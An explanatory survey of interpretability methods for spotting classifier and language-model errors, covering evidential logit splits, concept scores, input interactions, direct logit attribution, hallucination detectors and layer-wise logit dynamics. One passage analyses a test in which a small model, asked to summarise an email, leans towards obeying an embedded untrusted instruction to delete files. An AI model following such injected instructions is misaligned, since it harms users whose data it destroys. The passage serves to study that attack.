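For patient D, the evidence for illness leaves e^(−5) = 0.0067 unassigned, and the evidence for health leaves e^(−3) = 0.0498 unassigned. The product for "ill" is 0.9933 × 0.0498 = 0.0495, for "healthy" 0.0067 × 0.9502 = 0.0064, and for the unassigned part 0.0067 × 0.0498 = 0.0003. The remaining 0.944 is contradictory. Dividing the three products by their sum, 0.056, gives the beliefs in the table.

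A and B have the same probability, although the tests give no evidence about A and conflict strongly about B. At 0.50 a doctor would doubt the prediction anyway. The difference between C and D could be more useful, because their shared probability of 0.88 looks fairly safe. We can't tell from the theory whether patients like D get more wrong diagnoses, so that would have to be tested on data.

Denœux tested the idea on 462 South African men, 160 of whom had had a heart attack. A logistic regression model used age and LDL cholesterol to predict which men had had one. An age above about 50 was evidence for a heart attack, as was a cholesterol level above about 6.87. The evidence was therefore weak for a man near both cut-offs and conflicting for a young man with high cholesterol.

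The usual rule, which picks the more probable class, was wrong for 31.4% of the men. A more cautious rule names a single class only if the belief in it exceeds the most belief that the evidence allows in the other, and otherwise names both. It gave the right class for 45.8% of the men, the wrong class for 12.0%, and both classes for 42.2%. Where it named both, the usual rule was wrong about 46% of the time, which is little better than chance. But a simple probability threshold would also avoid choosing a class for men whose probability was near 0.5, and the experiment did not test one.

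The cautious rule also guards against missing evidence but hardly at all against conflicting evidence. With two classes, it returns a single class only if the belief in it exceeds one half, and otherwise returns both. Evidence of 0.6 for illness and none against gives a probability of 0.65 but a belief of only 0.45, so the rule returns both classes. Evidence of 5 for and 4.9 against gives a probability and a belief of 0.52, so the rule returns only "ill". Catching confident errors may require more caution about conflict than about missing evidence.

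Training fixes the weights βⱼ and the sum of the αⱼ, but not how that sum is divided among the features, so it doesn't determine the evidence. Adding 4 to every patient's evidence from one test and subtracting 4 from the other changes no one's probabilities, yet it turns patient A's evidence into patient B's and patient C's into patient D's. With more than two classes, the evidence is even less determined, because adding the same weights to every class also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

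Denœux resolves this by choosing the division with the smallest sum of squared evidence over the training data. In effect, the rule measures each feature's evidence from its training average and shares the remaining constant equally. With several classes, it also subtracts the average weight across classes. This makes the division reproducible, but "conflict" now means conflict relative to an average training example.

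### Ranking concepts that people can name

Few units have an obvious meaning, so some researchers work with concepts instead. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, use CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors. CLIP's usual logit for a class is 100 times the cosine between the image's vector and the vector for the class name. Their method, ORCA, compares the image with several short descriptions of each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel.

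For small sets of classes, the language model GPT-3.5 suggested descriptions and the researchers chose ten per class by hand. For larger sets they took 20 or 25 per class from an existing collection, or ten for one set of satellite images. ORCA then works as follows:

1. It scores the image against every description of every class.
2. It keeps the K highest scores, where K is the number of descriptions per class.
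3. It predicts the class with the most descriptions among those K, and the confidence is that class's share of them.

Suppose K is 4 and the top four descriptions belong to camel, camel, horse and camel. The prediction is "camel" with a confidence of 0.75. A rank-aware version gives the four places weights of 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.14, which makes the confidence 0.77. If the horse description had come first, the confidence would be 0.66.

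Nguyen and colleagues tested both versions on five image sets with two CLIP models. The baselines combined three ways of computing the logits with three confidence scores, including MSP. One way of computing the logits, DescCLIP, averages the concept scores of each class. The main measure was the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong predictions that a system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the right ones. The table gives this rate, in per cent, for the CLIP model ViT-B/32.

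| Images | MSP, class names | MSP, averaged concepts | ORCA, counting | ORCA, rank-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | 72.9 | 71.3 | 69.2 | 71.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images, 10 classes) | 80.2 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images, 45 classes) | 80.4 | 82.3 | 86.3 | 76.5 |

The paper's headline results are cuts of 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet, with the counting version of ORCA, and 9 points on EuroSAT, with the rank-aware version. Even after the cuts, the threshold lets through about 70% of the errors. With the other CLIP model, the best cuts were 2.9 points on ImageNet and 2.6 on EuroSAT.

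Overall ranking changed less. AUROC rose from 0.794 to 0.809 on ImageNet with the rank-aware version, but averaging the concepts had already raised it to 0.808. On CIFAR-10, the counting version had the lowest false positive rate in the table but a lower AUROC than MSP (0.873 against 0.889). The counting score can take only a few values (at most ten when K is 10), so usually no threshold accepts exactly 95% of the correct predictions. The false positive rate then depends on how the software handles ties.

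ORCA also changes the predictions. On EuroSAT, accuracy rose from 41% with class names to 50% with the rank-aware version, so the two methods were ranking different sets of errors. The comparison shows that the whole system improved, but it doesn't show how well concepts would detect the original classifier's mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute overconfident errors to scores that use only class logits. Their explanation is close to the idea that correct and incorrect predictions can share a logit, but they don't make that claim or compare correct and incorrect predictions with matched logits. ORCA's concept scores don't add up to the class-name logit, because CLIP computes that logit from the class name alone and ORCA ranks or counts the concept scores. Only DescCLIP's logit is an average of concept scores.

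ORCA measures the image's vector in other directions, some of which may not affect the class logits. It could therefore separate two images with identical class logits, but it doesn't explain where the original logit came from. In one example, the standard model classifies a ship photographed near a road as an automobile with high confidence. ORCA's confidence is much lower because its top concepts are divided between classes, including "four wheels" for automobile and "trailer" for truck. In another, a distant sailboat looks like an aeroplane, and the top concepts belong to aeroplanes and birds. But if a misleading background matched the descriptions of only one class, ORCA would be as confident as MSP.

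### Concepts that add up to the logit

A true split into concepts rewrites the final features as a combination of concept directions:

f = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + r

Here dᵢ is the direction for concept i, uᵢ is how strongly the concept is present, and r is the part the concepts don't capture. Substituting this into the margin formula gives one contribution per concept, a constant, and a contribution from r. The concepts replace the units in the sum, and the total stays the same as long as r is included.

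*Contrastive Concept Importance* learns ten concepts for each class from the last activations of an image classifier. The method attributes the margin to these concepts by following the margin's gradient from a point where every concept is absent to the actual image. If only a linear layer follows the activations, each concept's contribution is its strength times its weight in the margin, the same calculation as for units.

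Splitting the logit alone can be misleading, as the results for beagles show. One of the ten beagle concepts strongly reduced the beagle's margin over the English foxhound, which a list of concepts that matter for "beagle" would not reveal. Another concept was important for "beagle" in general but much less important for choosing between beagle and foxhound.

To check the contributions, the researchers removed the two highest-ranked concepts from the activations for 202 pairs of classes. This changed the margin more than removing random concepts did. When the removed concepts favoured the rival, it also changed the margin more than removing the concepts most important to the predicted class overall. The concepts reproduce the activations imperfectly, so the researchers advise against relying on the exact size of the contributions.

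*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting the concepts inside the classifier. A sparse autoencoder between two layers rewrites the activations as a combination of a few concepts. The later layers receive only the rewritten activations, so r never reaches the logit. The autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 are active at each position in the image.

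The layers around it are also of a special type, called B-cos. They have no added constants, and each one multiplies its input by a table of weights that depends on the image. Multiplying the tables together gives one weight for each concept and class, even if several layers lie between the concept and the logit. Each logit is then exactly the sum of its concept contributions. ImageNet accuracy was less than three percentage points lower than that of the same B-cos networks without concepts.

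Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used this to examine a photograph of basketball that the network labelled as volleyball. They took the twelve largest contributors to each of the two logits and picked six.

| Concept | Contributes to |
|---|---|
| Ball | Both logits |
| Jerseys | Both logits |
| Person in a sports shirt | Both logits |
| Limbs | Both logits |
| A concept that automatic labelling named "volleyball" | Volleyball only |
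| A concept that automatic labelling named "basketball" | Basketball only |

Much of the volleyball logit therefore came from things the two sports have in common. An older method that learns separate concepts for each class produced what looked like the same floor concept for each sport and could not link the two.

The researchers chose this single error as an illustration. They did not compare it with a correctly labelled volleyball photograph that had the same logit. One would need that comparison to find out whether the contributions reveal mistakes, because a real volleyball match also has balls, jerseys and limbs.

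Even when concept contributions add up exactly to the score, deleting a concept may not change the score by the amount of its contribution. In FaCT, the weights depend on the image's activations, so deleting one concept can change the contributions of the others. The researchers tested deletion on eight images from each of 50 classes. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by two common importance measures. In earlier layers, a few concepts were active in every image, and deleting those caused most of the sudden drop in accuracy. These concepts probably represent the average activation. FaCT's ranking still did best when the researchers kept them from being deleted.

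### Splitting the output by combinations of inputs

Units and concepts are parts of the network, but one can also split its output by parts of the input, such as words or image patches, and measure how much each combination of these parts adds. This requires running the model on versions of the input with some parts masked, meaning replaced by a neutral value.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose we measure how strongly a model leans towards "beginner" by the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and get these invented results:

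| Visible words | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3 |
| "green" | −2.5 |
| "hand" | −2 |
| Both | 2 |

"Green" alone adds 0.5 and "hand" alone adds 1. Together they should then take the output from −3 to −1.5, but it reaches 2. The extra 3.5 is the AND interaction of the two words, an effect that occurs only when both are present:

2 − (−2.5) − (−2) + (−3) = 3.5

For a set S of any size, the formula is

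I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty one, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are visible. Adding up all the interactions and the output with everything masked gives back the output for the full input, here −3 + 0.5 + 1 + 3.5 = 2, or a probability of 0.88.

An OR interaction is an effect that occurs if at least one part of a set is present. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) give the example of a review that calls a film boring and disappointing, where either word is enough to make the review negative. To use both AND and OR interactions, one divides each output into an AND part and an OR part, then splits each separately.

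For any division, the interactions reproduce the output for every masked version of the input. The formula produces one AND interaction for each masked version, or 1,024 for ten words, so it would fit any function, including a table of random numbers. The exact fit is therefore no guarantee that interactions describe how the model reasons, though researchers in this field often present it as one. Stronger evidence is that a few interactions are often enough to approximate the output. Qin and colleagues show that the largest 3% to 5% closely approximate a language model's outputs.

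Unlike unit contributions, interactions can contain information that the final features lack. Two inputs with identical final features may give different outputs once some of their words are masked. The number of model runs needed to compute interactions doubles with each additional word, so researchers usually choose about ten words or patches to study.

### Correct judgments reached through wrong patterns

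*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) applied the method to four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them built for legal work, using 100 legal cases per task. Two senior lawyers chose ten phrases in each case, and a group of 16 legal experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. A phrase could be forbidden because, for example, it described what someone other than the defendant had done. An AND interaction counted as reliable if it included a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. For an OR interaction, the reliable share was the fraction of its phrases that were relevant.

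In one case, Andy bit Charlie, and Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. The legal model SaulLM correctly chose "Assault" for Andy. Some of the largest effects on that answer were:

| Phrase | Whose act or its result | Effect on "Assault" for Andy |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | Andy | 0.47 |
| "bit" | Andy | 0.33 |
| "with a shovel" | Bob | 0.93 |
| "injuring" | Bob | 0.19 |
| "death" | Bob | −1.04 |

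Only 41.5% of the total size of the effects was reliable. The three phrases about Bob have large effects that almost cancel, summing to 0.08, so together they barely change the final score. A second legal model, BAI-Law, also gave a correct judgment, and 44.5% of its effects were reliable. Across all tests, more than half of the interactions were unreasonable by the experts' standard, and roughly 60% of the effects cancelled out.

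These figures fit the idea that a model can reach a correct answer for poor reasons. But the study looked at judgments that appeared correct and didn't test whether unreliable interactions were more common in incorrect ones. If they are equally common in both, they can't be used to detect errors. In a robbery case, replacing the victim's occupation, "a judge", with "a volunteer" changed SaulLM's answer from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned". This is more direct evidence of a fault in the model because it doesn't depend on the interaction analysis being valid.

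In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later looked more closely at cancelling effects in image and text classifiers that trained for so long that they began to overfit, improving on their training examples but not on new ones. At that stage, interactions between many parts of the input appeared in a minority of examples, and their effects mostly cancelled. These complex interactions were also less likely than simple ones to recur in new examples.

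The examples with the highest loss fell into two groups. Most had many interactions that cancelled, while the others had few interactions. This resembles Denœux's distinction between conflicting and missing evidence, although the groups were found by masking inputs instead of adding up features. Some examples with a lot of cancellation still got high confidence, because they also had many simple interactions that pointed the same way. Cancellation might provide information that the score doesn't in these cases, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the networks misclassified them. They also computed the interactions for the true class, which isn't available in deployment, so a detector would have to use the predicted class.

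Qin and colleagues tested how stable interactions are in 50 open language models by making trivial changes to multiple-choice prompts, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". One question asked which animal does not lay eggs, and such a change switched a model's answer from the correct one, dogs, to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The interactions seem to show which part of the question the model stopped using.

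However, even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were unstable. Qin and colleagues called an interaction unstable if its sign reversed or if its size more than doubled or fell by more than half. They see this instability as a hidden weakness of the models. Either way, it is a problem for error detection, because a signal that changes this much between equivalent prompts with the same answer mostly reflects something other than correctness.

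### The split is not unique

Some of the instability may come from the method. Suppose a model's log-odds for "negative review" are 0 when both "boring" and "disappointing" are masked, and 2 when either or both are visible. Two sets of interactions describe this perfectly:

| | "boring" | "disappointing" | Both words, AND | Both words, OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND interactions only | 2 | 2 | −2 | – |
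| OR interactions only | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |

Described with AND interactions, the model appears to count each word separately and then subtract 2 for counting twice, whereas an OR interaction describes it with a single rule. By the legal study's measure, 67% of the effects cancel in the AND version and none in the OR version, although the model and sentence are the same.

Researchers usually choose the division that minimizes the total size of all interactions. Here the totals are 6 and 2, so they would choose OR. In real models the choice is less clear. Chen and colleagues ran this search twice on the same sentence and language model, BERT, changing only the starting values. The 100 largest interactions of each kind from the two runs overlapped by only 21%.

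Noise makes the problem worse for large combinations. If each output contains independent noise with variance σ², an interaction between k words has variance 2^k σ², because the formula adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. For ten words, that is 1,024 times the variance of a single output. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) both report that slight noise in the output can greatly change the interactions. Both still minimize the total, and they describe a correction that learns a small noise term and removes it. So when an interaction between four words changes after a trivial edit to the prompt, it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the model's use of those words and how much from the split.

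Chen and colleagues propose favouring interactions that appear in several networks trained for the same task. Their method jointly splits the outputs of two networks into interactions and penalises those that only one network has. The two networks then share more interactions, as expected, since the method rewards sharing. This may be a sensible way to learn what a task requires, but it is less suited to finding one model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that two networks with the same design and similar accuracy usually had complex, cancelling interactions on almost entirely different examples. If those interactions are a sign of errors, Chen and colleagues' method would tend to remove them.

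## Splitting a transformer's score by layer, component and source

Most language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers, networks whose layers all add to one running sum. A score can therefore also be split into the amounts each layer added. Unlike the contributions of the last layer's units, these amounts can differ between two predictions whose final features are identical.

### The running sum

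A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer then adds two vectors to it. The first comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. The second comes from a feed-forward layer, which uses only the vector at the current position. Researchers often treat feed-forward layers as the main store of facts learned in training.

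After L layers, the running sum at the position that predicts the next token is

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the embedding and aₗ and mₗ are the vectors added by attention and by the feed-forward layer in layer l. The model then normalises the sum. In a common version, it divides h by its root mean square s and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The last layer computes the logits from the result. If r is a token's row of weights with those constants multiplied in, its logit is

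z = r · h / s = r · e / s + Σ (r · aₗ / s + r · mₗ / s)

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the score. This method is called direct logit attribution. The contributions add up exactly because s is held fixed at its value from this run. To split the margin between two tokens instead, we use the difference between their rows. We can split the attention term further, since aₗ is a sum over heads and each head's output is a sum over earlier tokens.

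Gao and Gao (2026) checked this decomposition on small open models in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Their prompts listed sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and ended with a new sentence to label. The contributions of all heads and feed-forward layers added up to within 0.05 of the answer's logit. No head directly contributed more than 0.2, so an answer with a logit of 1.3 needed at least seven heads.

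### Different paths to the same final features

The split can contain information that the final features lack, as an invented example with two-number vectors shows. Suppose a model is choosing between "Paris" and "Lyon", and the difference between their rows is (2, −4).

| | Added in run 1 | Contribution to the margin | Added in run 2 | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0.4 |
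| Attention | (4, 1) | 0.8 | (−2, 2) | −2.4 |
| Feed-forward layer | (2, 0) | 0.8 | (8, −1) | 4.0 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 2.0 | (7, 1) | 2.0 |

The root mean square of (7, 1) is 5, so each contribution is (2x − 4y)/5. Both runs have the same final features, so they get the same scores. But in run 1 attention and the feed-forward layer both favour "Paris", while in run 2 attention favours "Lyon" and the feed-forward layer outweighs it. Recovering this difference requires recording the vectors during the run, because infinitely many sets of vectors sum to (7, 1).

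If the attention contribution came from a document that named Lyon, the second answer would look suspicious. But opposing contributions also occur when a model works well. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that push against whichever label appeared most recently in the prompt. Removing them nearly tripled the average margin in favour of the right answer, but left the model biased towards the latest label. A detector that treated every negative contribution as a warning would therefore also flag useful corrections.

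A component's direct contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Attention contributes 0.8 to the margin in run 1, but removing it would raise the margin from 2 to 2.83. The sum would then be (3, 0), with a root mean square of 2.12. Attention had made the whole vector longer, so normalisation shrank the other contributions. This calculation assumes that the feed-forward layer would add the same vector as before, although in a real model its input would have changed.

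### Splitting the weights into features

One can also split the row r instead of the running sum. A token such as "bug" has only one row, whether the text is about insects or software, so its logit can't show which meaning raised it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of a language model's last layer. It rewrites each row as

wᵥ = μ + Σ zᵥᵢ dᵢ + rᵥ

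where μ is the average row, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵥᵢ is how much token v uses that feature, and rᵥ is what the features miss. For two tokens A and B and final features f, feature i contributes (z_Aᵢ − z_Bᵢ)(f · dᵢ) to the margin. The average row cancels, and the missed part appears as a separate residual.

In one test, the small open model Qwen3.5-2B had to summarise an email containing an untrusted instruction to delete files. When asked for the next action, it gave "delete" a logit 4 higher than "summarize". The table splits this margin into parts, and negative numbers favour "delete".

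| Tokens most closely linked to the feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| deleting, deletes, deleted | −2.938 |
| _delete, Delete, delete | −1.700 |
| Delete, delete, deletion | −1.606 |
| sum, Sum | +0.969 |
| communicate, communicates | +0.933 |
| summary, Summary | +0.922 |
| All other features | −0.703 |
| Residual | +0.123 |
| Total | −4.000 |

The six largest features contribute 6.2 logits towards "delete" and 2.8 towards "summarize", and smaller contributions bring the margin to −4. For a fixed pair of tokens, the final features determine these contributions, so they can't distinguish the two runs in the Paris example. He and colleagues also combine the method with direct logit attribution, which gives a table that does depend on the path, with a row for each group of features and a column for each layer. A layer with a small total may add a large amount through one group of features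 and subtract most of it through others.

Splitting the score by feature is less precise than splitting it by layer. On six models, the features alone gave the right sign and came within 50% of the true margin in 72% to 81% of comparisons, against 58% to 67% for the best simpler method on each model. Only 23% of the comparisons with the smallest margins met this standard, compared with 97% of those with the largest. The average error was about 0.7 logits in every group, which is large relative to a margin of 0.5 but small relative to a margin of 10.

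The features also depend on the training run. When the researchers trained three autoencoders on the same rows, a third one recovered 72% to 75% of the related tokens that the other two agreed on. According to He and colleagues, two autoencoders can reproduce the same score while dividing it differently among their features. A detector trained on one autoencoder's contributions therefore wouldn't work with another's.

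### Tracing a token's probability to its sources

Language models that answer from retrieved documents, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation, still sometimes make statements that the documents don't support. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect these statements by splitting the probability of each token in an answer among seven sources: the user's question, the retrieved text, earlier tokens of the answer, the current token, the feed-forward layers, the final normalisation and the initial embedding.

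The method first multiplies the running sum by the last layer's weights after each component and applies softmax. This gives the probability that the token would have if the model stopped there. Each component's contribution is the change in that probability. Here are invented figures for the token "Paris" in a model with one layer:

| Point in the run | Probability of "Paris" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
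| Initial embedding | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After attention | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| After the feed-forward layer | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| After the final normalisation | 0.90 | 0.29 |

The readings before the last row use the unnormalised sum, so the final normalisation receives whatever difference remains.

The next steps turn these changes into inputs for a detector:

1. TPA divides the attention contribution among the heads. It computes each head's direct contribution to the token's logit and gives the head a share proportional to e raised to that contribution. If two heads contribute 2 and −1, their shares are 95% and 5%, or 0.191 and 0.009 of the 0.20.
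2. It divides each head's amount among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights. If the first head gives 70% of its weight to the retrieved text and the second gives 10%, the retrieved text gets 0.191 × 0.7 + 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.134.
3. It adds up the amounts over all layers, so every token of the answer has seven numbers that sum to its probability.
4. It averages these numbers separately for each of 18 parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numerals. This produces 126 numbers for the whole answer.
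5. Five classifiers made of decision trees, trained on answers labelled as supported or unsupported, vote on the result.

The grouping reflects the idea that stored knowledge is a normal source for words like "the" but a more suspicious one for a name or a dosage.

### What an exact sum proves

Lu and colleagues present a theorem that the contributions of all components sum exactly to the token's probability. The sum would be exact whatever the intermediate readings were, because each one is added once and subtracted once. If the two middle probabilities in the table were 0.50 and 0.30, the contributions would be 0.01, 0.49, −0.20 and 0.60, which still sum to 0.90. The exact sum therefore can't show that the readings measure what each component did.

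Softmax compresses large margins, so a component's share also depends on when it acts. Two layers that make the same change to the logits can get very different shares if the margin is small at one and large at the other. Direct logit attribution avoids this because it doesn't apply softmax.

A more serious problem with the division among heads is that every head in a layer gets a share with the same sign, because powers of e are always positive. In the example, the second head lowered the logit of "Paris" by 1 but still gets a positive share of 0.009. Suppose instead that attention lowered the probability by 0.20, because the logits of rival tokens rose more than that of "Paris". The first head, which raised the logit of "Paris" by 2, would then get 95% of the decrease. TPA therefore can't represent heads that oppose each other within a layer, like those that Gao and Gao found.

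Lu and colleagues chose this weighting for numerical stability. If two heads contributed 2 and −1.9, shares proportional to their logits would be 20 and −19 times the total. But the exponential weighting does little to separate heads with small contributions. In a layer with 32 heads that all contribute between −0.1 and 0.1, each head's share would be about 3%, and the result would depend mostly on the attention weights.

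Attention weights are an imperfect guide to sources, because a token can get a large weight and contribute almost nothing. Gao and Gao describe heads that put their weight on the first token of the prompt when there is nothing relevant to copy. In TPA the prompt begins with the user's question, so if the same happens there, the question gets a share for attention that brought in no information. The exact split over tokens in direct logit attribution avoids this flaw because it includes the vector each token supplies as well as its weight.

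### How well the sources detect unsupported answers

A detector can work even if its inputs are poor explanations, as long as they differ between supported and unsupported answers. Lu and colleagues tested TPA mainly on RAGTruth, a set of human-labeled answers from several open models. They compared it with many other methods, including ReDeEP, which Sun and colleagues published earlier in 2025, and NoVo, which uses the lengths of vectors from selected attention heads. The table gives AUROC for separating supported from unsupported answers.

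| Model | ReDeEP | NoVo | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.787 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 0.842 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 0.792 | 0.824 |

The Qwen answers were new, and another language model labelled them. That model's labels matched the human labels for 82% of a sample of 450 Llama2-7B answers.

ReDeEP contrasts only two sources, a set of attention heads that copy from the retrieved text and a set of feed-forward layers that supply stored knowledge. It treats an answer as suspicious when stored knowledge dominates. Lu and colleagues argue that this contrast is too narrow because other sources, such as the question and the final normalisation, also matter. Their ablations partly test this claim. The next table compares F1 scores, which are high only if a detector catches most unsupported answers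 and raises few false alarms.

| Model | ReDeEP | TPA, averaged over all tokens | TPA, averaged by part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.719 | 0.706 | 0.724 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.798 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.695 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

Without grouping by part of speech, the method using seven sources did slightly worse than ReDeEP, which uses two, on both Llama2 models and better only on Llama3. On the Llama2 models, its advantage over ReDeEP therefore seems to come more from tracking which kinds of word draw on which source than from using more sources. Leaving the final normalisation out of the seven sources still lowered F1 by 5.8 points on Llama3-8B, while leaving out the current token slightly improved the result on Mistral.

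A large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals was a sign of an unsupported answer in Llama2-7B but of a supported one in Llama2-13B. This difference is a reason to train a separate detector for each model. It also makes it hard to say what the normalisation source measures, especially since that source is a remainder.

The seven numbers for each token sum to its probability, so the detector also gets ordinary confidence as an input. Lu and colleagues count this as an advantage. But their ablations only remove one source at a time or change the grouping, so they don't show how well a detector would do with only the average probability for each part of speech.

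The second dataset, Dolly, is weaker evidence because it has only 100 answers per model, fewer than TPA's 126 inputs. TPA had the highest F1 on two of the three models and did worse than ReDeEP on Llama2-7B. One of the other methods has a listed AUROC of −0.0089, which is impossible, so the AUROC figures are best ignored.

TPA is also limited to tracing a contribution back one step. If the model copies a date from the retrieved text into its answer and later reuses the date from there, TPA assigns the later contribution to the answer so far, not to the retrieved text. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses relevance propagation, which passes a token's score backwards through the layers to the input, keeping the total constant at each layer. It then combines the word-level results into links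 between passages. In the paper's examples, unsupported passages depended more on the answer so far and less on the retrieved text.

The detector's verdict depends on what the passages mean as well as on internal signals. For each passage of the answer, the detector uses the internal split to select the earlier passages with the strongest links. It then gives the text of all these passages to a small language model trained to check whether texts agree.

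### Class scores from layer to layer

In *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman (2026) estimated what an image classifier would have predicted at each layer and looked for instability, rather than dividing the final logit. They attached a small linear classifier to every layer of ViT-Large, an image transformer, and trained these classifiers to predict the true class without changing the network itself.

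For each image, their method records the predicted class's logit and those of its closest rivals in the last few layers and in the final output. It also summarises how the ranking changed. Suppose the leading classes at the last five readings were

- beagle, beagle, beagle, beagle, beagle for one image
- foxhound, cat, foxhound, beagle, beagle for another.

The leader never changes for the first image and changes at three of the four steps for the second, so their switch rates are 0 and 0.75. The two images could still have the same final logits. Other summaries include how many different classes led and how early the final class took the lead for good. A linear classifier combines all these numbers to predict whether the network is wrong.

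The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged images that are real errors as the detector flags more images. A random score would therefore have an area about equal to the error rate.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
| Entropy | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Margin | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
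| Linear classifier on the highest final logits | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Linear classifier on internal activations | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

The fairest comparison is with the classifier trained on the highest final logits, because both methods learned from examples of errors. LogitDynamics beat it by 0.036 on ImageNet and 0.027 on CIFAR-100 but was slightly worse on Places365, a set of photographs of scenes. On CIFAR-100 the strongest competitor was the simple margin, which LogitDynamics beat by 0.023. With 15% of the images held out for testing, that result is based on only about 100 errors.

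The gain on ImageNet suggests that the earlier layers contain useful information that the final logits lack. But the small classifiers were also trained on labelled images that the original network had not seen, so part of the gain could come from this extra training. More generally, readings from intermediate layers depend on how the reader is trained. He and colleagues fitted two such readers to the same language model, one on English text and one on Chinese. Given identical activations, the two readers ranked different tokens first for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. For two readers fitted on different texts in the same language, the figure was only 1% to 10%.

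Beigelman and Freiman also trained their error detector, LogitDynamics, on one image set and tested it on the others. This is possible because its inputs, ranked logits and switch rates, don't refer to particular classes. LogitDynamics lost less accuracy than the other methods, while the classifier on internal activations did much worse. Including the switch rates, which summarize how the ranking changed, raised the result by an average of 0.016 on the other sets but lowered it by 0.011 on the image set used for training. The gain on that set therefore came from the logits at earlier layers.

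### Indirect effects and self-repair

The main objection to direct contributions is that they miss indirect effects. A component can change a score by changing what later components add, and direct logit attribution assigns that change to the later components. In Gao and Gao's labelling task, for example, heads in the middle layers mark each label in the prompt with the kind of sentence that came before it, and heads in later layers use the marks to find the right label. Swapping one example's sentence for one of the other kind lowered the margin by an average of 2.87. Changing only the vectors that the later heads use to match the labels accounted for 2.35 of this. But the heads that made the marks make no direct contribution through them, because the marks are in the running sums of other tokens.

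*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) compared direct contributions with the effects of removing components. It studied sign errors that five open language models made when computing determinants and when using integration by parts, a method from calculus. In a typical case, a model computing the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix wrote a minus where it needed a plus and got the wrong answer, although it did everything else correctly. The researchers replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, which is its logit minus the logit of the other sign.

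The table shows attention heads for which the two measures disagree.

| Head | Task | Direct contribution to the wrong sign's lead | Change in the lead when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 60, head 5 | Integration | about 0 | −1.01 |
| Gemma, layer 60, head 4 | Integration | −0.01 | +1.36 |
| Phi, layer 36, head 33 | Determinants | +2.89 | −0.46 |
| Phi, layer 36, head 33 | Integration | +3.99 | −0.23 |

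The two Gemma heads contribute almost nothing directly, but removing one weakens the wrong sign and removing the other strengthens it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these heads act through later feed-forward layers. The effects were about half as large on new problems, and removing either head alone did not change the written sign. Removing all the heads in that layer identified as favouring the wrong sign reduced that sign's lead by an average of 0.80 on the new problems and reversed the sign in 5 of 73 cases, while removing comparison heads reversed it in none.

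The Phi head shows the opposite mismatch. Its direct contribution of 2.89 was the largest of any head in the study, but removing it lowered the total by only 0.46, and even that small effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. In the first test, the other contributions must have risen by about 2.4 to offset the loss. Earlier researchers called this self-repair, because later components make up for the missing one. The final normalisation can also compensate somewhat, as it did in the Paris example.

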